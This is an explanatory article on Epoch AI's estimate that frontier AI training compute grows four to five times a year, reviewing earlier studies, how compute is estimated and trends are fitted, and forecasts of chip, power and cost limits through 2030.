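# Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year

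## What is training compute, and how fast did earlier studies say it was growing?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in an AI model's final training run, which adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to fit the data. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, and compute is easier to measure than the other two inputs to progress, data and algorithms. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI systems. In May 2024 its researchers Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán concluded in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that training compute had recently been growing by a factor of four to five a year, and they recommended that figure as a starting point for forecasts. Earlier researchers had studied many of the same systems and reported growth rates ranging from 1.4-fold to elevenfold a year.

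Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is for practical purposes a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) They write large totals in shorthand, so 3e23 means 3 followed by 23 zeros. Some papers instead use the petaflop/s-day, the number of operations a machine performs in one day at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6e19 FLOP.

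Growth rates come either as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, or as a yearly factor. To turn a doubling time of d months into a yearly factor, raise 2 to the power 12/d:

yearly factor = 2^(12/d)

A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year, and 5.6 months means about 4.4 times. Over five years, the faster rate compounds to a 200,000-fold increase and the slower one to about 1,700-fold.

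### Estimating a model's compute

Developers often leave the total out of their papers, and outsiders then have to reconstruct it. One method counts operations from the design of the model and the amount of data. When a network processes a piece of data, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about two FLOP per parameter. Training then sends an error signal backward through the network. The backward pass requires two calculations, one for how the error depends on the parameters and one for how it depends on each layer's inputs. Each is about as large as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. That makes six FLOP per parameter for every token, the word fragment that a language model reads. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the sum is:

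6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3e23 FLOP

OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes the same calculation in an appendix. The exact count of 174.6 billion parameters gives 3.14e23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The appendix leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because it typically makes up less than a tenth of the total. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

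The other method starts from the hardware:

number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For GPT-3, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips running for 14.8 days at 24.6 trillion operations per second each, about 20 percent of the chip's peak of 125 trillion. Multiplying chips, time and speed gives the same total as before, 3.14e23 FLOP. However, OpenAI supplied both the measured speed and the total number of operations, and the 14.8 days may have been calculated from them, so the close match doesn't count as a check on the total.

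AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, is a better test of the two methods. In 2018, OpenAI's researchers used both to estimate its training compute. Multiplying the peak speed of its two graphics cards by five and a half days of training and an assumed utilisation of 33 percent gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, while counting operations gave 0.0054. When Epoch AI compared the methods on a few other models, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is usually a guess. For GPT-3, combining the known chips and training days with a standard assumption of 30 percent utilisation would have given 4.8e23 operations, about 50 percent more than the true figure.

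For many recent models, neither method has good inputs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guidelines for the database, gives a 90 percent range of threefold either way for well-documented models, tenfold for less certain ones and 31-fold for the most speculative. GPT-4 is in the last group because its entry relies on second-hand reports about its training. Errors this large would make a comparison between two models unreliable. They have less effect on a growth rate fitted over a decade in which compute rose by many orders of magnitude, unless the estimates for recent models are all too high or all too low.

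All of these figures leave out the trial runs developers use to test designs, because developers seldom report them. They also leave out the compute used to run the model after training. Nor do they measure a company's total computing power, which can grow at a different rate from the size of its largest training run.

### The 2018 trend and its critics

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the first influential estimate in OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018. They gathered 15 relatively well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and were documented in enough detail to estimate how much. Compute had risen more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. The line of best fit showed compute doubling every 3.4 months. Under Moore's law, by which chips double in power about every two years, it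 would have risen sevenfold over the same period.

Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They saw room for further growth because the hardware behind the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

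Two guest posts on the website of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, examined what the figure implied. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to offset tenfold growth in compute every year, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace it would reach $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP and comparable to the Manhattan Project, in five to six years. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would extend this growth by another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

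OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the same data also supported a more pessimistic view. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each doubling had produced less progress than they realised, and growth that fast would also end sooner. He added that the data covered only the best-funded projects, and Amodei and Hernandez had indeed picked heavy users of compute on purpose. Those projects matter a great deal if progress depends on what the single richest team can do, and much less if it depends on what a typical talented researcher has to work with.

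Growth slowed sooner than Carey's ceilings would have forced it to. Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data in 2021 and found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarises Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Cost is very unlikely to have been a hard limit at that point, because GPT-3 took perhaps $5 million of computing, a tiny fraction of what Carey thought a technology company could afford.

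In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*, which examined the limits to this growth. They extended the 2018 trend using the prices Google charged to rent its chips. Had the trend continued, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. By October 2024, a single training run would have cost a larger share of GDP than the Apollo programme did in its peak year, and by June 2026 it would have cost more than the entire US GDP. If the amount of compute per dollar doubled every two years, that last threshold would be delayed only until May 2027. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 one model would need every accelerator chip in every cloud datacentre for three years, and they described how hard it had already become to split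 a model across thousands of chips without communication between the chips slowing the training.

The cost argument against the 3.4-month rate is hard to fault. Their wider expectation, that progress would come to depend more on algorithms and specialised applications than on scale, has held up less well. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

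Lohn and Musser also help explain Lyzhov's result. They put the 2018 trend line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release, between five and six times the 3,640 that GPT-3 used. That gap is surprisingly small, given that the record had barely doubled since October 2017 while the trend line had doubled nine times. It was small because the earlier record holder, AlphaGo Zero, was far above the trend. Extending the line back to October 2017 at the same rate gives about 35 petaflop/s-days, whereas Carey puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860, some fifty times higher. Growth was therefore bound to look stagnant when measured from AlphaGo Zero and rapid when measured up to it.

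### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a larger dataset of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had advanced the state of the art and was notable in some other way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or being historically important. Systems from 2020 onward were too new to have a citation record, so for those they used their own judgement. They then made log-linear fits, plotting the logarithm of compute against publication date and drawing the best straight line. The slope of that line gives a constant yearly growth factor. To allow for errors in the estimates, they repeated the fit 1,000 times on resampled data, each time multiplying every model's compute by a random number between one half and two.

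Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, growing about 1.5-fold a year, close to Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5.0 to 6.2. The study dates the change to 2010 rather than to AlexNet in 2012 because researchers were already training competitive deep networks on graphics chips by 2010. Starting in 2012 gives nearly the same growth rate.

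The third era is more speculative. Starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies produced a group of systems that used about a hundred or more times as much compute as the main trend. Fitted alone, these 16 large-scale models had a doubling time of 9.9 months (interval 7.7 to 17.1 months), or growth of about 2.3 times a year. The researchers first picked the group by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. A looser threshold, which admits a dozen more models, lengthens the doubling time by only a month or so, so the slow growth does not depend on the exact cut-off. The slow growth could still be noise, and the researchers also mention the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets and the possibility that companies were keeping their biggest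 models secret.

### Why the 2018 and 2022 rates differ

The 2022 study included far more systems than the 2018 study, covered four more years, and allowed for two trends where Amodei and Hernandez had assumed one. To separate the effects of these differences, its appendix gives one fit of the new data for the period the 2018 study covered and another for the years after it.

| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
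|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 9.5× |
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 6.3× |
| Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 16× |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 6.3× |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 7.2× |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) | 2.6× |
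| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 4.3× |

The number of systems explains very little of the difference between the estimates. With twice as many models over the same years, the doubling time is 3.7 months, close to the 2018 figure, so Amodei and Hernandez were right about the period they studied. Extending that period to February 2022 is enough to lengthen the doubling time to 5.7 months.

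In that last row, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half, which can happen only if the level drops in between. The line for the first period ends at about 1e21 FLOP, and the line for the second begins at about 5e19, twenty times lower. The AlphaGo systems raised the end of the first line, and the many ordinary models published after 2017 lowered the start of the second.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer the explanation that large-scale models split off in late 2015 and that the 2018 study mixed them with regular-scale models. They cite Lyzhov's finding that the single trend had not lasted beyond 2017, and the sudden jump in spending behind projects such as AlphaGo Zero. A single trend that slowed from a doubling time of 3.7 months to 4.5 would not explain the drop at the end of 2017. The paper's table only partly supports the split. Excluding the large-scale models shrinks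 the drop from twentyfold to fivefold but does not remove it. If the break comes at the start of 2016 instead, the two lines for regular-scale models do meet, at about 3e18 FLOP. Slopes fitted to four or five years of scattered data depend a good deal on where the window begins and ends, so the figure for the full decade deserves more trust than any of the shorter ones.

A few systems can have the same effect among the largest models. The paper also gives a separate trend for models that set a new record for compute. Their training compute doubled every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022. Without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, the doubling time fell to 7.5 months and the points lay much closer to the trend line.

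The paper's summary for general readers, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), suggests that analyses built on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards fast growth by about a factor of two, measured by doubling time. Switching from the old figure to the new one lowers the estimated growth from 11.5 times a year to 4.4.

For the largest training runs, though, the 2022 paper gave a different growth rate, 2.3 times a year, based on 16 models grouped by eye. In 2024 Epoch defined the top of the range differently, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released.

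## How did Epoch arrive at four to five times a year?

Epoch AI fitted growth trends to several overlapping groups of models and found rates from about four to nearly ten times a year. It judged that "four to five" was the best short description of recent growth. Much of that judgement concerned which models count as frontier models and whether growth at the frontier changed pace around 2018.

### The models

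By May 2024 the database held compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, compared with the 98 models from 2010 to 2022 that Sevilla and colleagues had used. A model counted as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it achieved a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, it was historically important, or a product using it had many users.

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, contributors found the models through literature reviews, benchmark leaderboards, historical accounts, conference papers and personal suggestions. When a developer released several sizes of one design together, contributors typically left the smaller ones out of statistical work so that the design would not carry too much weight.

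Epoch AI acknowledges that its dataset is missing many notable models and has no compute estimate for others, which could bias the growth estimate. Obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones, and adding small recent models without their older counterparts makes growth look slower. Growth also looks slower when companies disclose little about their largest models. Only this second problem matters much for frontier models, because a small model never ranks in the top ten by compute.

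Epoch AI has also changed its definition of "notable" since 2024. As of June 2026, the rules in its *Inclusion* require 5,000 citations instead of 1,000. They also admit any model that cost more than $1 million to train, or more than 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model if that is higher. A model can now be notable simply because its developer used a lot of compute, so newer growth rates for notable models cover a somewhat different group of models.

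### Fitting a trend

As in 2022, Epoch AI's basic method was a log-linear fit, a straight line that assumes compute grows by the same factor every year. To test that assumption, Epoch AI compared the fit with three alternatives. A kinked exponential has two straight lines with different growth rates that meet at a break date. A discontinuous exponential also has two lines, but they need not meet, so compute can jump or drop at the break. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising, and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. For the kinked and discontinuous fits, the researchers chose the break date that gave the best score while leaving at least ten models on each side.

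A broken line always fits past data at least as well as an unbroken one, even if the break is an accident of the sample. The Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, corrects for this by charging for flexibility:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here L measures how probable the data would be if the fitted trend were true, k is the number of quantities that the fit can adjust, and n is the number of models. The fit with the lowest score is preferred. With 333 models, each additional adjustable quantity adds about 5.8 points to the score, so including it helps only if the better fit lowers the score by more than that. As a rule of thumb, Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) treats a difference of less than 2 points as insignificant, 2 to 5 points as weak evidence, and 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

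As a second check, the researchers used cross-validation. They divided the models into ten groups, fitted the trend to nine, measured its prediction error on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. A curve that merely fits quirks of the data does poorly at predicting the models left out.

The intervals around each growth rate again come from refitting the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the models. A 90 percent interval contains the middle 90 percent of the results. It shows how much the rate depends on which models happen to be in the sample, but not how the rate would change if the group were defined differently.

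### The results

| Group | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 – May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 | 90% |
| Notable models since the 2022 paper | Feb 2022 – May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 | 90% |
| Frontier models | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 | 90% |
| Recent frontier models | about 2018 – May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | 90% |
| Notable language models | June 2017 – May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 | 90% |
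| Recent top language models | mid-2020 – May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 | 90% or 80% |
| OpenAI's top models | Aug 2017 – May 2024 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2 | 90% |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 – May 2024 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1 | 90% |
| Meta AI's top models | July 2015 – May 2024 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1 | 90% or 80% |

For top language models and for Meta, Epoch AI labels the interval 90 percent in the article's text and 80 percent in its summary of results. If 80 percent is right, a 90 percent interval for top language models would run from roughly 2.7 to 8.1.

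The second row was meant to show whether the trend had held since the previous study, but two years of scattered data are not enough to tell. Although its central estimate is close to the long-run rate, the interval includes both near-stagnation and growth of more than tenfold a year.

The company trends cover models that at some point ranked among a company's own ten largest. These trends are also noisy. If the researchers had used only OpenAI's flagship GPT models, the rate would have been 10.9 times a year, but that estimate is based on five models and has an interval of 4 to 63. The researchers left out Anthropic because it was newer and had released fewer models.

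Google's estimated growth rate depended on the choice of curve. The researchers wanted to know whether Gemini Ultra, then one of the largest language models, meant that Google's training compute had begun to grow faster. A fit with a jump in January 2018 scored 34 BIC points better than a straight line but did worse in cross-validation. With separate lines before and after a break, estimated growth after the break was 3.5 times a year if the lines had to meet and 5.2 if they did not. The researchers kept the single straight line and concluded that Gemini Ultra was consistent with Google's earlier growth.

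### Which models count as frontier

The old statistical cut-off for large-scale models compared each model with others released around the same time. Epoch AI replaced it with the top-ten rule because the new rule is less sensitive to outliers and small models, and because it produces a list closer to what the researchers intuitively regard as the frontier.

This choice affects the estimate more than the uncertainty in the fits does. On the 2024 data, the old cut-off gives growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010 (interval 3.4 to 4.0), while the top-ten rule gives 5.3 (interval 4.9 to 5.7). The intervals don't overlap, and after five years the higher rate would give six times as much compute as the lower one.

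The choice of ten models matters much less. When the researchers varied the group from the top 5 to the top 20, growth stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. This narrow range also suggests that uneven coverage in the database doesn't have a large effect on the trend. The database covers recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so the ten largest models were probably a more select group in 2024 than in 2012, which could by itself make the trend steeper. But a top-20 rule includes more of the few early models than a top-5 rule does, so if uneven coverage had a large effect, the two rules should give noticeably different rates.

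### The slowdown around 2018

Growth at the frontier has not been constant since 2010. Lohn, who co-wrote the 2022 study of the limits to compute growth, reported in December 2023 that it had slowed. He took Epoch's data and kept only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line, with slower growth after about 2017, fit the data better than a straight one by 32 points on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

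He took the bend as an early sign that rising costs and diminishing returns were discouraging companies from building ever-larger models. The gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Using OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems, he calculated that a model costing $10 million to train would solve them about 64 percent of the time, one costing $100 million 74 percent, and one costing a trillion dollars only 91 percent.

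Epoch AI found a similar bend with the top-ten rule. After the researchers excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, a line with a bend scored 21 points better than a straight one, and it also did better in all 1,000 resamples. The bend fell at the start of 2018, with growth of 4.2 times a year afterward. Its date is uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Growth had been much faster before, with a fitted rate of 6.9 times a year for frontier models released between 2010 and June 2020.

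Epoch AI notes in its overview of large-scale models that the two AlphaGo programs were the first models to use more than 1e23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Most of that compute went into simulating games to generate training data. The researchers considered this unusual for modern machine learning, so they excluded both programs from their preferred fit.

Over the whole period since 2010, the exclusion makes no difference. The growth rate is 5.3 times a year either way, because two high points near the middle of a trend raise the line without tilting it much. They have a large effect once the line can bend, as the rates after the break show:

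| | Lines must meet at the break | Lines may jump at the break |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo models | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) |
| With the two AlphaGo models | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero came out in 2017, just before the break. If the two trend lines have to meet at the break, these models raise the start of the second line and flatten it, which lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3 times a year. If the lines can jump, the second one starts lower and climbs faster. In the main text, Epoch AI calls 3.3 the best fit with the AlphaGo models included. But in the appendix, the version with a jump scores 6 points better, which is strong evidence by Lohn's rule of thumb, and a footnote names it as the preferred model.

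A later analysis by Epoch AI avoids the problem by starting in 2018, after both programs. A single line fitted to 63 frontier models gave growth of 4.2 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The result changed little when the researchers used the top 5 or top 15 models instead, or started a year earlier or later. This analysis supports a recent rate near four better than any of the broken lines do, because the researchers didn't have to decide how two lines should join.

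The cause of the slowdown is less clear. Epoch AI suggests that there was a "compute overhang" until about 2018, meaning that experiments used far less computing power than was already available. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could expand quickly on modest clusters of graphics chips. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. The researchers say they are not confident in this explanation.

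The overhang explanation fits the timing better than diminishing returns do. Lohn's calculation concerns models costing $10 million or more, but GPT-3 came two years after the supposed break and cost perhaps half that. AlphaGo also fits it reasonably well, since its developer was unusually well equipped and went far past the level at which others had to slow down. But a single bend in scattered data is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

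### Why language models grew faster

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year, about twice the rate for frontier models in general. Epoch AI measured this trend from June 2017, when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared. It had compute estimates for only 21 notable language models from earlier years.

Language models started well below the frontier. The largest training runs of 2017 were for Go, and no language model was trained on a similar scale until Google's Meena in 2020, according to Epoch AI. Until then, developers could increase language models' training compute faster than the frontier grew, because other kinds of AI had already reached larger scales. Once language models were themselves the largest models, their training compute could grow only as fast as the frontier.

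For the ten largest language models, Epoch AI dated this change to June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release, and estimated growth of 5.0 times a year afterwards. The interval for the date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. A fit with a jump at the same date gives 6.7 times a year instead. Its BIC score is better by a negligible 0.6 points, and it does slightly worse in cross-validation. The researchers chose 5.0 as their summary but accepted that the data were also consistent with growth of up to seven times a year.

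Among all notable language models, a straight line scored better than any line with a break, perhaps because smaller models had been catching up for longer. The fit that allowed a jump put the break in November 2022 and growth after it at 71 times a year, with an interval from about 4 to nearly 10,000. The interval is so wide because only eighteen months of data follow the break.

### Settling on four to five

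The rates for frontier models since 2010, OpenAI's top models, Meta's top models and notable language models are all above five times a year, the top of the range that Epoch AI recommended. The researchers gave more weight to the recent trends, and for those they preferred lines that meet at the break. This gave 4.2 for frontier models and 5.0 for top language models. Lines that can jump at the break would have given 4.8 and 6.7 from the same data, and "five to seven" would have been the natural summary. In both cases the BIC scores of the two versions differ by less than 2 points, so the choice was a matter of judgement.

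They also argued that the figure was more credible because so many methods gave similar results, including a check against the known sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups share many models. GPT-4 is a notable model, a frontier model, a top language model and one of OpenAI's largest, so an error in its speculative compute estimate would affect all four trends.

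Epoch AI could not rule out that growth among notable models had accelerated. Their compute grew 3.2 times a year up to June 2020, compared with 4.1 over the full period. When the researchers fitted a kinked line, the change came in December 2018, and growth since then was about 5.6 times a year. The straight line has a BIC score 6 points better, but the kinked line did better in 42 percent of the resamples. A chi-squared test, which penalises flexibility less, also favours the kink, with a probability of about 1 percent that chance alone would improve the fit this much. That test overstates the evidence for a kink, because the researchers had already searched for the most favourable break date. The interval for the recent rate runs from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year, because in some resamples the break came as late as autumn 2023 and only a handful of models determined the slope.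 Frontier models show no such acceleration. A straight line fitted them better than hyperbolic growth in every resample, and their kinked line bends downward.

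## What has the growth rate been used to forecast?

Epoch AI tested whether its recommended growth rate of four to five times a year could have predicted the training compute of the largest models of 2023. It started with GPT-3's training compute (3e23 FLOP, May 2020) and projected it forward at a constant rate to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) |
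|---|---|---|
| Predicted at 4× a year | 1e25 | 4e25 |
| Predicted at 5× a year | 3e25 | 8e25 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the model | 2e25 | 5e25 |

Both estimates fall between the two predictions. This is weak evidence that the rate can forecast compute, because both models were in the data used to calculate it. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had to choose between the earlier growth rates of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Those rates put the largest model at 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP in March 2023 and 2e25 to 3e26 FLOP in December 2023. Epoch AI considers such a projection reasonably consistent with the outcome, but the ranges are so wide that the actual values were likely to fall within them.

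The choice of starting point also made the forecast more accurate. Fourfold annual growth from AlphaGo Zero, which Carey estimated took about 1.6e23 FLOP to train, would give 3e26 FLOP in March 2023, about 14 times the estimate for GPT-4.

The choice between fourfold and fivefold annual growth makes little difference over three years, but over six years the first multiplies compute by about 4,100 and the second by about 15,600. If growth starts from Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP at the end of 2023, the largest run six years later would use 2e29 FLOP at the lower rate and 8e29 at the higher.

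### Chips, time and money

Epoch AI separated the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 into three sources. The number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation seems to have risen only slightly, by about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with an estimate. By 2025 the largest clusters had more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

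Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may overtake a rival who started earlier. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier language models will reach that length around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* allows runs of up to a year, which moves the date to about 2029. If developers then kept adding computing power at the same pace, training compute would grow 3.2 times a year instead of 4.8. The lower figure comes from only 19 models and has an interval of 2.3 to 4.3.

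To stay on the old trend, developers would have to build clusters faster or spread each run across more sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, which is enough for the slower trend but not for the old one.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their figure is an amortised cost, which charges each run for only part of the purchase price of its hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, lists growth of 3.5-fold a year in cost and fivefold a year in compute.

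Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49 times a year. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore implies that costs grow about 3.4 times a year, which is consistent with the dashboard's cost trend. Over six years, costs would multiply by about 190 at the older rate and 1,800 at the newer one.

### Could the trend last until 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether the physical supplies needed for this growth would exist. The researchers extended fourfold annual growth to 2030, which gave a training run of 2e29 FLOP, about as far beyond GPT-4 in compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. They estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. One constraint was chip supply, which they measured in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was then standard for AI training.

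| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

To estimate power needs, the researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP to train on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Without the longer duration, the run would need about 17 gigawatts.

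On the supply side, they expected the capacity of US data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 going to other uses and 30 left for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of that 30 and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

A run of 2e29 FLOP would also need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. The main limits on production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. The researchers expected output to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. In their central projection, 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for training. That would be enough for a run of 9e29 FLOP, even with the world's chips divided among competing companies.

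The data estimate depends heavily on images and video. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web held roughly 500 trillion, about 30 times as many. Under the usual scaling rule, a model's size should grow in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data would support 900 times the compute. That gives about 8e28 FLOP, less than half the target. Images and video could make up the difference, although nobody knew how much they would help with reasoning. The estimate excludes text generated by AI models, which might remove the limit altogether but would take a lot of compute.

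Latency is the most distant limit. Training has to go through a model's layers in order and its batches of data one after another, and each step adds a small delay. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit.

The researchers concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible, and that power would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. The low estimates for power, chips and data would each allow less than 2e29 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on none of the three turning out that low. The analysis gives less support to fivefold growth, because a run of 8e29 FLOP would need more power than a 5-gigawatt campus could supply and nearly all the chips in the central projection.

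The researchers assessed whether the cluster was feasible but did not try to predict whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost.

Erdil (2024), also writing for Epoch AI, later warned of difficulties in scaling beyond 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 target, unless developers could make batches much larger. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, compatible with the earlier figure of 6. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that growth could continue. It projected that, if trends continued, models would be trained with 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time, on clusters costing about $200 billion.

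In the same month, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that growth would soon slow. It argued that investors unsure of their returns would not commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They would pay for one increase in scale, see what the resulting products earned, and then decide on the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, which lengthens each round. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around when developers run out of natural text.

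The two Epoch forecasts differ mainly in how they expect investors to behave. The argument for a slowdown doesn't depend on a physical shortage, so evidence that enough power and chips could exist doesn't refute it.

### The supply of new chips

Training runs have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips because each run uses only a small part of it. In 2025 a single frontier run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity, according to Epoch AI, while the 2030 projection assumed that the largest run could use 26 percent, a tenfold increase in share. If installed capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expected, and runs stopped getting longer, fourfold to fivefold annual growth in training compute would bring the largest run to that share in three to four years.

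A company's total computing power ultimately limits its largest training run. Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. With xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the combined share was probably still under half. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If two companies with a 20 percent share kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years.

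From then on, their growth could not exceed the growth of the whole supply. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to the dashboard *Trends in AI*. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 on Epoch AI's figures. If sales keep growing at their current rate, growth in the stock will fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

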